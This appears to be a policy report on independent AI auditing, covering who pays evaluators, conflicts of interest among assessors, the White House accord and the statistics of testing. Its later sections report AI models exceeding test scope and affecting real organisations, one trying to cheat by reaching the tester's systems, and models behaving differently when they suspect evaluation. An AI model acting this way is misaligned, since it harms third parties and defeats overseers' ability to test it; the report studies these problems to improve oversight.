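Evaluators would have to be drawn from a short list, because only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A random draw among three evaluators would have limited value. A lab would also have to reveal confidential information to a firm it had not chosen, which it would accept more readily if the confidentiality rules were strict. Auditors need time to learn how a lab works, so drawing a new one each year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this initial work is substantial, as it is when a financial auditor learns a client's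 books.

#### Insurers and customers

An insurer that pays for an audit wants to know the real risk, because it loses money if it sets the premium too low. Brundage and colleagues therefore see insurers as natural clients for auditors. The arrangement works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to insure, such as a customer-service agent issuing wrong refunds. An insurer has less reason to pay an auditor to look for dangers that its policy excludes, or for catastrophic risks whose losses would far exceed its maximum payout. Insurers also compete for the lab's business, so they may not want a reputation for hiring the harshest auditors.

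Customers have a similar interest in the truth, at least before they buy. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records would want to know how often it leaves out an allergy. But every hospital could use the same report, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. A hospital that has already built its records system around the model may also prefer a reassuring answer, like the investor clients in the rating study, who had positions to defend.

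The state can pay too, although a government that wants its AI industry to succeed has an interest of its own.

#### Disclosed and standard terms

The mildest reform is to let the lab keep paying the auditor but publish the terms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a lab cannot shop for the auditor who accepts the narrowest contract. Requiring payment in advance is a similarly mild reform. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front, which stops an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating but does not stop it from hiring another agency next time.

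The Gujarat case is a reason to expect little from disclosure alone. Everyone there already knew that plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator thought so little of the reports that it hardly read them. Disclosure is more useful when its readers can act on it. A bank's security team might ignore a report from an evaluator that gets half its income from the lab it assesses, but most of the public will never see the footnote disclosing that income.

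### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors had hundreds of small plants to choose from, so losing one cost them little. An AI evaluator may have only five possible clients, so B in the earlier sum is much larger for the evaluator. Strobl and Xia, whose rating study Duflo and colleagues cite, similarly found a larger difference between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

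Having few clients might also help, because each assessment gets more attention and a scandal would be hard to hide. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation works better in audit markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience shows it is not enough without a regulator. Frontier AI has few clients as well as few auditors, so neither side can easily replace the other, and it is hard to say which side this favours.

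A lab can also punish an evaluator by refusing it access to the next model, whoever pays the fee. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to file an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it had to let in the auditor assigned to it. If a frontier lab paid into a common pool but could still decide who got access, an evaluator would have nearly as much reason to avoid displeasing the lab as it does now. Payment reform for AI probably needs to be paired with a duty to give evaluators access. The six companies that promised the White House outside audits will presumably still choose their auditors.

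Back-checks would be harder to copy. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one is cheating. With an AI model, honest evaluators can get quite different results because their set-ups differ slightly or because the lab changed the model between tests. A fair back-check would need a frozen copy of the model and an agreed procedure. Even then, it would more easily catch an evaluator that misreported its results than one that ran the easy tests and stopped early.

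There was also a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator willing to cut off a plant's power. Few such limits exist for frontier models. The public and the lab's own board would still learn something from more honest reports, but the fall in emissions suggests that the benefits are largest when an authority can act on the reports.

No known study has compared the findings of lab-paid and independently paid evaluators on the same AI model, and none has assigned evaluators to labs at random. There are too few frontier labs for an experiment with hundreds of participants like the one in Gujarat, but researchers could randomise by model instead. For each new model, a lottery could decide which of several qualified evaluators tested it for cyberattack skills and whether the lab or a common fund paid. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on a frozen copy of the model. The labs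 would have to agree to publish the results whatever they were.

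## Can an assessor also be an adviser or business partner?

The fee for an assessment may be a small part of the business between a client and its assessor. The assessor may also have advised the client, trained its staff or bought a lot of its software. Changing who pays for the assessment, as in Gujarat, would leave this other business in place.

### Judging your own advice

Suppose the company that ranks job applicants hires a consulting firm to write a procedure for detecting age bias. The procedure compares applicants under 40 with those over 40. A year later, an auditor from the same firm confirms that the company's staff followed the procedure and found only a small gap. But the tool treats 42-year-olds well and 58-year-olds badly, which the procedure misses because it averages everyone over 40 together. To report this, the auditor would have to tell a client that the auditor's own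 firm sold it a faulty method.

This is the self-review threat, and it can arise without a bad motive. Someone who thought last year that a single over-40 group was sensible will probably still think so, while an outsider might ask why the group was so wide.

Letting assessors advise has some merit, because they already understand the client's system and a small company would otherwise have to pay a second firm to learn it. So the rules generally let an assessor point out faults and explain requirements, but not design the solution. For example, an assessor may report that the client doesn't test the oldest applicants separately, but telling the client to test them in five-year age bands with a specific script would be advice. Findings and advice can be hard to separate, because a good finding often makes the solution obvious.

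A business partnership can give an assessor a financial interest in a client's product, even if the assessor had no part in designing it. For example, an assessor that resells the product will lose sales if the product gets a bad name. Rules on consultancy don't necessarily cover this.

### What the rules forbid

#### Article 31 of the AI Act

Article 31 applies only to notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider whose system they assess, the provider's competitors, and other operators with an economic interest in the system. A notified body, its top management and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgement in the assessments the body is notified to carry out. This applies in particular to consultancy.

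The article does not define consultancy, so it is unclear how detailed a gap analysis can be before it counts as consultancy. The article also applies to the notified body rather than to the whole corporate group. If one subsidiary of a testing firm is a notified body and another sells advice on AI, the notifying authority has to decide whether the advice compromises the assessments. Article 33 extends the requirements to a subsidiary that does part of the assessment, but not explicitly to one that only advises.

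Almost all AI assessments now on sale are voluntary, and Article 31 does not cover voluntary assessments. For these, the limits come from accreditation standards, which apply only if the assessor is accredited for the work.

#### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, has the most detailed rules on advice. It defines consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system, such as by writing a client's procedures.

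| What the client receives | How ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats it |
|---|---|
| A general course on the standard | Allowed, if the trainer offers no solutions specific to the client |
| A finding that something is missing | Allowed, but the auditor must not suggest the solution |
| Procedures written for the client | Forbidden to the certifier and to any entity it controls |
| Internal audits | Forbidden for certified clients; a certifier that has done them should wait at least two years before certifying the system |
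| Consultancy from a related company | A significant threat; waiting at least two years is a recognised remedy |

A certifier is also not allowed to suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper for clients who use a particular consultant. A firm therefore cannot advertise its sister company's advice as a shortcut to its own certificate.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, similarly bars a certifier and the entities it controls from designing the products it certifies or offering consultancy to its clients. It is less strict about related companies that the certifier doesn't control. If one of them consults for a client, the certifier's managers and the people who make certification decisions may not take part in the consulting, and the consultants may not take part in the certification decision. The standard sets no minimum time that the certifier itself must wait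 between consulting for a company and certifying its products. This matters because European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies that use the AI Act's own procedure.

#### Financial auditors after Enron

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain services, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and taking over internal audits. The client's audit committee, a group of independent board members, must approve other services, such as tax advice, in advance.

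A list of forbidden services is easier to enforce than a general duty to be impartial, because anyone with the invoices can check whether a firm sold one of them. But the ban applies only to services for the client being audited. An accounting firm can audit one technology company and design systems for its competitor, so it may hesitate to criticise a method at the first that it recommends to the second. The Act's bans also apply only to auditors of financial statements, so they don't cover a different firm that a listed AI developer hires only to assess its models.

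Accounting researchers disagree about how much consulting fees influenced audits before the ban. Some studies found weaker audits where the fees were high, and others found no effect. For AI assessors, the case for a ban rests mostly on the self-review argument and on how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an assessor has softened a finding.

### SGS: from gap analysis to certificate

In *EU AI Act Compliance & Assurance Services*, SGS advertises an "end-to-end" range of services, from gap analysis and "governance alignment" to conformity assessment and certification. SGS also trains clients' staff and tests AI systems for bias, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. It can assess a company against EN 18286, a European standard for the quality management system the AI Act requires.

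Much of this is compatible with the rules. A gap analysis that only lists what is missing resembles the first stage of a certification audit, which checks whether the client is ready for the second stage. General training is also allowed. "Governance alignment" is assessment if it means comparing a client's policies with the Act, but consultancy if it means rewriting them. SGS also offers to help clients "assess and strengthen" their transparency practices. If it then certified those practices, its work to strengthen them would need closer scrutiny.

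Even a gap analysis without advice is a mild form of self-review. Suppose a firm gives a hospital supplier a list of 14 gaps, the supplier spends six months closing them, and the firm's certification auditor then finds a fifteenth. The supplier will reasonably ask why the firm didn't mention it earlier, and the auditor can avoid that awkward conversation by deciding that the gap is minor.

SGS describes its assessments as independent, but its description of its services does not explain how it separates advisers from certifiers. It presumably has rules for this, because it is already a notified body under EU laws on medical devices, radio equipment and machinery. A buyer could ask whether the people who did the gap analysis will be involved in certification, and which services would prevent SGS from certifying the buyer for a time.

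### Bureau Veritas and Amazon

In April 2026 Bureau Veritas (2026) launched an AI audit that it developed with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Auditors review documents, visit the client and test its systems against eight criteria, such as robustness and fairness. The client gets what Bureau Veritas calls an independent report on its AI maturity. An AWS tool called AI Risk Intelligence (AIRI) automates the document review and testing, which cuts an audit from several weeks to a few days.

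The auditors also recommend fixes for the problems they find. This is probably acceptable in a maturity report, because it doesn't lead to a certificate. It could be a problem if the client later asked Bureau Veritas to certify its AI management system and the recommendations had been specific enough to count as consultancy.

AWS is a business partner with its own interests in the client's technology. The AWS centre that built AIRI also helps companies design and deploy AI, so a client could build a system with the centre's help, run it on Amazon's computers and have an auditor test it with the centre's tool. Any risk that the centre's engineers tend to overlook might be missing from both the design and the test.

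This would not make the audit worthless. Laboratories buy scales without falling under the manufacturers' control, but they also check the scales against reference weights. Bureau Veritas could check AIRI similarly by running it on systems with known faults, some hosted by AWS and some by a competitor, and publishing how many faults it found in each group. The launch announcement says that Bureau Veritas adapted the tool to its own audit process and that human auditors use the results. It mentions no safeguard specific to the partnership with AWS, though the contract or the firm's procedures may include one.

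### Joint ventures

A joint venture can link advice and testing that a single firm would have trouble selling to the same client. PwC Germany, DEKRA and the city of Hamburg founded CertifAI, a company that tests AI. PwC sells consulting as well as audits, and DEKRA is a testing firm. Suppose PwC's consultants designed a bank's controls for a credit-scoring model, and the bank then hired CertifAI to test the model. Even if CertifAI's testers had never met the consultants, a bad result would embarrass one of the company's founders. The bank's customers would at least want to know about the connection. This example is hypothetical and is not evidence that CertifAI has done such work or handled it badly.

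TÜV AI.Lab is less of a problem, because its five TÜV owners are all testing firms and it mainly develops criteria and test methods for general use. ISO does not count general information as consultancy. If the lab advised a particular developer, the strictest ISO rule might not apply to its owners. That rule covers entities under a certifier's organisational control, and the lab may not be controlled by any one of its five owners. In that case, the weaker rules for related companies would apply.

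Firms have good reasons to set up such ventures. Few can afford a full team of machine-learning experts for a market that is still small, and five firms sharing one team will probably get better tests than if each had two people of its own.

### Assessors who help write the standards

Assessors also influence the standards they will later apply. This is normal under the AI Act. Article 31 requires notified bodies to take part in the European standards organisations, send representatives, or at least keep up with the relevant standards. The specialist evaluators similarly wrote AEF-1, a standard for their own work.

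An assessor on a standards committee stands to gain if the standard requires more assessment, although it is not strictly reviewing its own work, since it does not build the product. It might favour a yearly audit over one every three years, or a test that few other laboratories can run. This is hard to police because the yearly audit may also be safer. Standards committees reduce the risk by including manufacturers, who have the opposite interest, and by putting drafts out for public comment. Those safeguards work less well if the people harmed by AI systems have no representative on the committee.

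### The White House accord

The rules above mostly concern certifiers and European notified bodies. The largest new source of work for AI assessors may be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which none of those rules governs. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text has four layers:

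1. Internal controls monitor what frontier models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The fourth layer is a safeguard because an auditor who reports to independent board members can take a finding to them if the safety team's managers dislike it. But the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. It also names no auditors and is not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out, though Trump called it morally binding.

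#### The December deadlines

On 3 December the White House announced dates for the commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". They must have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

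The order of these dates makes it more likely that auditors will review their own work. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for its controls. In January, the staff writing those standards will have very little time and an expert on AI controls under contract. If they ask the auditor to help, it will later judge controls that it helped to design. The companies could avoid this by barring the auditor from the drafting, but the published commitments don't require them to.

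The word "monitor" could cause a similar problem. In the accord, the company monitors its models and the auditor assesses whether the controls work. An auditor who also monitored the models day to day would be part of the control system, and someone else would have to check that monitoring. The White House may only have been summarising loosely.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Under this agreement, the companies being assessed would write the criteria, rather than the assessors. Even a completely independent auditor could then have to measure a lab against a standard that the lab and its competitors had made easy to meet.

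#### What other auditors say

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from firms that sell such audits. Avani Desai, chief executive of the security assessor Schellman, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. In one example, a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls agrees to a narrow assessment of them and issues a favourable report. A customer might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

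Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Desai also proposes minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman would do well under such rules because it already holds accreditation that many of its competitors lack. The article discloses that Schellman sells this kind of assurance. Desai also concedes that experience in assurance does not automatically qualify someone to assess every aspect of an AI system, a point that a pure advertisement would probably have left out.

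Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells security and AI audits, has a similar complaint. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he calls for rules for auditors under the accord, partly because firms that cut corners can otherwise undercut those that do the work properly. Such rules would be in A-LIGN's interest, but undercutting is also how lenient assessors would drive out strict ones, and a firm that loses bids to cheaper competitors is well placed to notice it.

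*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a lab might defend itself in a lawsuit by citing an auditor's report that covered only cyberattacks, even though the plaintiff suffered some other harm.

A law can require audits without settling who is fit to do them. Illinois has passed an AI safety law that requires developers to have an audit, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observes that the profession the law describes does not yet exist. Firms with related skills are entering the field. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, offer guidance to company boards on behalf of the accounting firm EY, which sells both consulting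 and audits. General guidance is harmless, but a board that hired EY's consultants to set up its AI controls should choose an auditor from another firm.

### Anthropic's evaluators

The Jerusalem Post's report on the December deadlines names no auditors, but Anthropic has named several outside evaluators, one of which is a close business partner.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during development and talk to the people who build it. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

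The two companies already did a good deal of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would form a joint business group with Accenture to help other companies use its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So Accenture uses Claude, earns money by helping clients use it, and now evaluates its safety.

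On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter on embedded evaluation. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they evaluate. It does not define "significant", but Accenture's business with Anthropic seems to qualify. Several signatories run organisations that compete for evaluation work, and the condition would exclude many of their largest competitors. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake of that kind.

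In favour of the choice, Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and a specialist laboratory may know much less about that. Accenture is also so large that the evaluation fees can hardly matter to it. And it has reason to want the truth about Claude, because its clients will blame it if a system it installed goes wrong. But if its evaluators found a serious flaw, Accenture might not want to publish it. The firm could quietly protect its own clients, whereas a public report would damage a product it had trained thousands of people to sell.

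None of this shows that Accenture's evaluators have been or will be lenient. The work has just begun, and the firm may separate Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude projects. Readers of the evaluators' first report would want to know whether the two groups are separate, and whether the evaluators' bonuses depend on Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

#### The safeguards Anthropic describes

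Anthropic, which is paying Accenture directly for its work, has acknowledged part of the problem. It says that pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a test of independence under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on equity is easy to check, but it would not rule out an evaluator that is the company's customer or sales partner. It is debatable whether Accenture depends on Anthropic operationally, since it could switch to another company's models but would have to retrain a lot of people.

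Anthropic also uses more than one evaluator. It has given employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR, works with SecureBio, and is in early talks with others. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. If METR and Accenture examined the same safeguard and disagreed, readers could ask why. The open letter recommends several evaluators for much the same reason. But readers can compare evaluators' findings only if their tasks overlap and both publish. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

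Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced these arrangements, before the White House set the December deadline. The company did not say whether METR, SecureBio or Accenture would be its external auditor. The choice matters because METR and Accenture have very different relationships with Anthropic.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

Licensing would let the state enforce rules on conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator could lose its licence for consulting for a lab it assesses. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only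 by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, so an evaluator's warning might not be enough to stop a release. Anthropic promised to rewrite another part of the bill, on overriding state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

Anthropic, one of the companies the evaluators would assess, would have a freer choice among them without licensing. But there are good arguments against a licence at this stage. The British government rejected a regulated profession as premature because nobody has agreed on the best way to test AI. A licence that required insurance, formal procedures and years of audit experience would be easy for a large accounting firm to obtain and hard for a non-profit with 20 staff. It could therefore favour the firms that do the most consulting for AI companies.

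A licence rule against advising a lab and then assessing it would be easier to write today than an examination in testing methods, which would be hard. A bill without licences could still ban evaluators from selling certain services to the labs they assess, as Congress did for financial auditors after Enron, and require them to disclose publicly their other business with each lab.

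## Can established firms test frontier models?

An assessor with no ties to a lab is of little use if it cannot run the right tests. Testing firms have a sound method for AI systems that do one defined job, such as finding fractures on X-rays. But frontier models can be used for many tasks, and finding out whether one could help someone break into a power company's network takes different skills and a different kind of evidence.

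### Testing a system with a defined use

The white paper by TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners sets three requirements for a valid test:

1. A definition of the use that is precise enough for an outsider to draw test cases from it at random.
2. Minimum performance requirements, based on the risks of that use.
3. A statistical test of those requirements on independent cases drawn from that use.

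The white paper illustrates the first requirement with software that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red. Software that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong will score 80% if the tester picks parts at random from production, but 50% if the tester picks equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but a buyer can't understand either one without knowing how the tester chose the parts.

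For the fracture software, the definition would cover the X-ray machines, the parts of the body and the ages of the patients. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have seen developers get this wrong. For example, a developer might train and test a system meant for all of Europe only on data from German-speaking countries, or imitate difficult conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures.

The minimum performance requirements come from the business case, the law and an analysis of what could go wrong. The tester must also decide how much risk of wrongly passing a system is acceptable. The white paper bases this on the remaining risk the developers are willing to bear, although with fracture software, patients would bear most of it.

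The statistical test makes it less likely that software passes by luck. In the white paper's example, software must classify at least 90% of cases correctly, and it gets 94% right. With 100 test cases, software with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least this well about 12% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the software doesn't pass. With 200 cases, the figure falls to about 3% and the software passes. The provider therefore has a reason to pay for a large enough test.

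Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by luck. A system that falls just short of a requirement has roughly a 5% chance of passing any one test. If its maker could try 20 times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one pass would be about 64%. The white paper discusses a similar problem, in which a tester checks many requirements on the same data. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. But an assessor can only correct for attempts it knows about, and a client may already have failed a test elsewhere.

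#### Why the test cases must be new

A system can also score well because its test data overlaps with its training data. The white paper describes an early version of a pneumonia detection study that used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and the validation data. The model could recognise patients instead of the disease, and its results got worse when the researchers corrected the split.

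Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that a fixed test set for certification would fail for a similar reason. Passing would be worth money, so information about the test would eventually get into training. They want testers to draw fresh cases after the developer finishes training the model. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, and the paper sets out the same three requirements.

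#### What else the tester checks

Testing accuracy on ordinary cases isn't enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) also lists robustness tests using extreme loads, deliberate faults, hostile inputs and changes in the incoming data, and a check of whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To test for bias, the assessor would compare results for different groups, which requires enough cases from each.

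Testers still have a lot of freedom in how they do this. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a certification scheme based on 38 documents, finds that laws and technical standards don't clearly specify which methods to use. Two competent firms could therefore test the same fracture software differently and reach different conclusions.

At TÜV AUSTRIA, certification takes three to four months and includes document reviews, interviews and a technical inspection. The firm then audits the system every year, and the client must renew the certificate after three years.

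### How much a clean test proves

For the most dangerous errors, the tester hopes to see no failures at all. Suppose the fracture software misses a serious fracture in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n.

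| Independent trials with no failures | Failure rate they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below 10% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 475 cases to support a claim of "below 1%".

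The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how many people use the system. A hospital using the software on 20,000 fractures a year could miss up to 200 of them at a failure rate of 1%. A chatbot handling 100 million conversations a day could go badly wrong 1,000 times a day even at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and represent real use. If the 300 X-rays came from 30 patients with ten images each, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, which would support only a claim of "below 10%". Likewise, if 30 of 300 patients were over 80, a clean result would support only "below 10%" for that age group.

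Unrepresentative cases are worse, because extra trials don't help. Suppose the tester uses only adults' X-rays, but a tenth of the hospital's patients are children, and the software misses one in five of their fractures. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%. The tester could run 300,000 adult cases without a miss and report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. The calculation would be correct for adults, but no one could tell from it that children had been left out.

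### What a frontier evaluation needs

Nessler and colleagues describe a limit of their own method when it is used on chatbots. A tester can sample typical first questions and measure how often the answers are correct or discriminatory. But a user who doesn't like an answer can rephrase the question and try again, so a test on random prompts does not predict what a determined user will eventually get the model to produce.

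Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 100,000 attempts. An ordinary user will probably never see this. Someone who uses a program to try 100,000 different wordings would have about a 63% chance of getting that help at least once, if the attempts were independent.

A tester can sample patients' X-rays from a given group of hospitals, but an open-ended model has no fixed population of uses to sample. Users think of new uses after release, developers connect the model to new tools, and attackers share the tricks that work. A tester could sample last month's conversations, but the most dangerous uses would be rare or missing. Finding no problems in 300,000 of those conversations would be good evidence about ordinary use but almost no evidence about a planned attack.

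#### Bringing out what the model can do

Frontier evaluators often look for the most that a capable person could get a model to do, which takes skill. An evaluator may try many ways of asking, give the model programming tools, let it work for hours and have the developer switch off its safety filters. If the model fails a task, the evaluator has to work out whether it lacked the ability or the test was badly set up. An inexperienced evaluator could easily conclude that the model is safe when the test was at fault.

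A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates the access involved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

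Even if none of the 43 runs had failed, the 3/n rule would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 7%. Each run of a long task can take a lot of computing power. If a task took an agent an hour, 300 runs would take 12.5 days one after another. Completing 300,000 runs in the same time would require 1,000 copies of the agent, and someone would still have to check the results.

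#### Keeping the test under control

The incident also shows that a frontier test can cause harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI had finished the first phase of this work by October and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

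In another test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The AI Security Institute reported that the model, trying to cheat, ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's test systems. The attempt did no damage.

A firm that wanted this work would need security staff who could contain a model, as well as people who could measure what it does. Testing firms already have experience testing dangerous things safely, since they expose batteries to extreme heat, as Juergens describes. But unlike a battery, a model might take actions to escape its test environment.

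#### Expert judges and early access

Some results need a specialist to interpret them. If a model writes instructions for growing a virus, a biologist may be able to judge whether each step would work and whether the instructions go beyond what textbooks contain, but a general software tester cannot. Cyber tests similarly need someone who knows whether the practice network resembles one a company would run.

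The evaluator also needs to get the model from the lab early enough for the lab to fix any problems before release.

### When a model suspects a test

AI models, unlike brake pads, may behave differently when they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI found that a model it tested before release had often considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story on the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

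A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave normally. But if the suspicion changes its behaviour, the test no longer represents real use, even when the tester has copied real tasks exactly. More trials would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covered a single environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice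 calls the result very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a tester can't correct the results by assuming that models always behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

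Hsu and Arnesen published this work at OpenAI. The comparison depends on records of how agents behave in real use, which an outside assessor would normally have to get from the lab, however good its own tests were.

Labs don't always publish enough for outsiders to judge how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card has little or no information on whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

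More realistic tests can make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. The tool is based on Petri, Anthropic's free test framework, but models considered whether they were being tested much less often in it than in Petri itself. A testing firm could also start from Petri, but it would have to keep making its tests more realistic as models got better at recognising them.

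### Who has the staff and the access

Published information allows only a rough comparison of assessors. The table compares one established firm, one specialist and one public institute, using staff figures from around the start of 2026.

| Assessor | AI staff | Published methods | Work on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV AUSTRIA | No figure in its announcements of its AI test hub and acquisition | Audit catalogue and statistical tests for systems with a defined use | Certification page limits the scheme to supervised learning |
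| METR | 21 to 50 in total | Reviews and reports on particular models | Tests models and has employee-like access at Anthropic |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Free test software and a method for detecting sabotage | Research on more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025 |

TÜV AUSTRIA gets much of its technical skill from partners. Half of the white paper's 14 authors work for the university in Linz (JKU) or the Hagenberg software centre rather than for the firm or its joint venture. JKU's project page *Zertifizierung von Deep Learning (TÜV III)* lists contract research for TÜV AUSTRIA that runs until February 2027. TÜV AUSTRIA says it also bought a majority stake in a statistics company. This is a sensible way to build a testing service, but it does not by itself provide people who can test a model's ability to attack computers.

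The certification scheme also has a narrower purpose. According to an undated TÜV AUSTRIA page, it is currently limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), a study of several such schemes, describes the scheme's initial focus as low-risk supervised learning tasks. TÜV AUSTRIA's 2023 position paper, *Requirements and proposed solutions for the assessment of AI systems*, says the method can also handle unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns without being given the answers. Neither the page nor the position paper describes a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

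In 2023, the firm's research partners, Nessler and colleagues, argued that fears of AI escaping human control applied only to systems that keep optimising themselves, and that nobody was seriously considering releasing such systems. Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test suggests that assessors also need to look for unwanted actions by models that a lab has finished training.

TÜV Rheinland's security tests of language models and TÜV NORD's planned tests are a useful start, but checking whether a customer's chatbot leaks data is a smaller job than measuring the full capabilities of an unreleased model.

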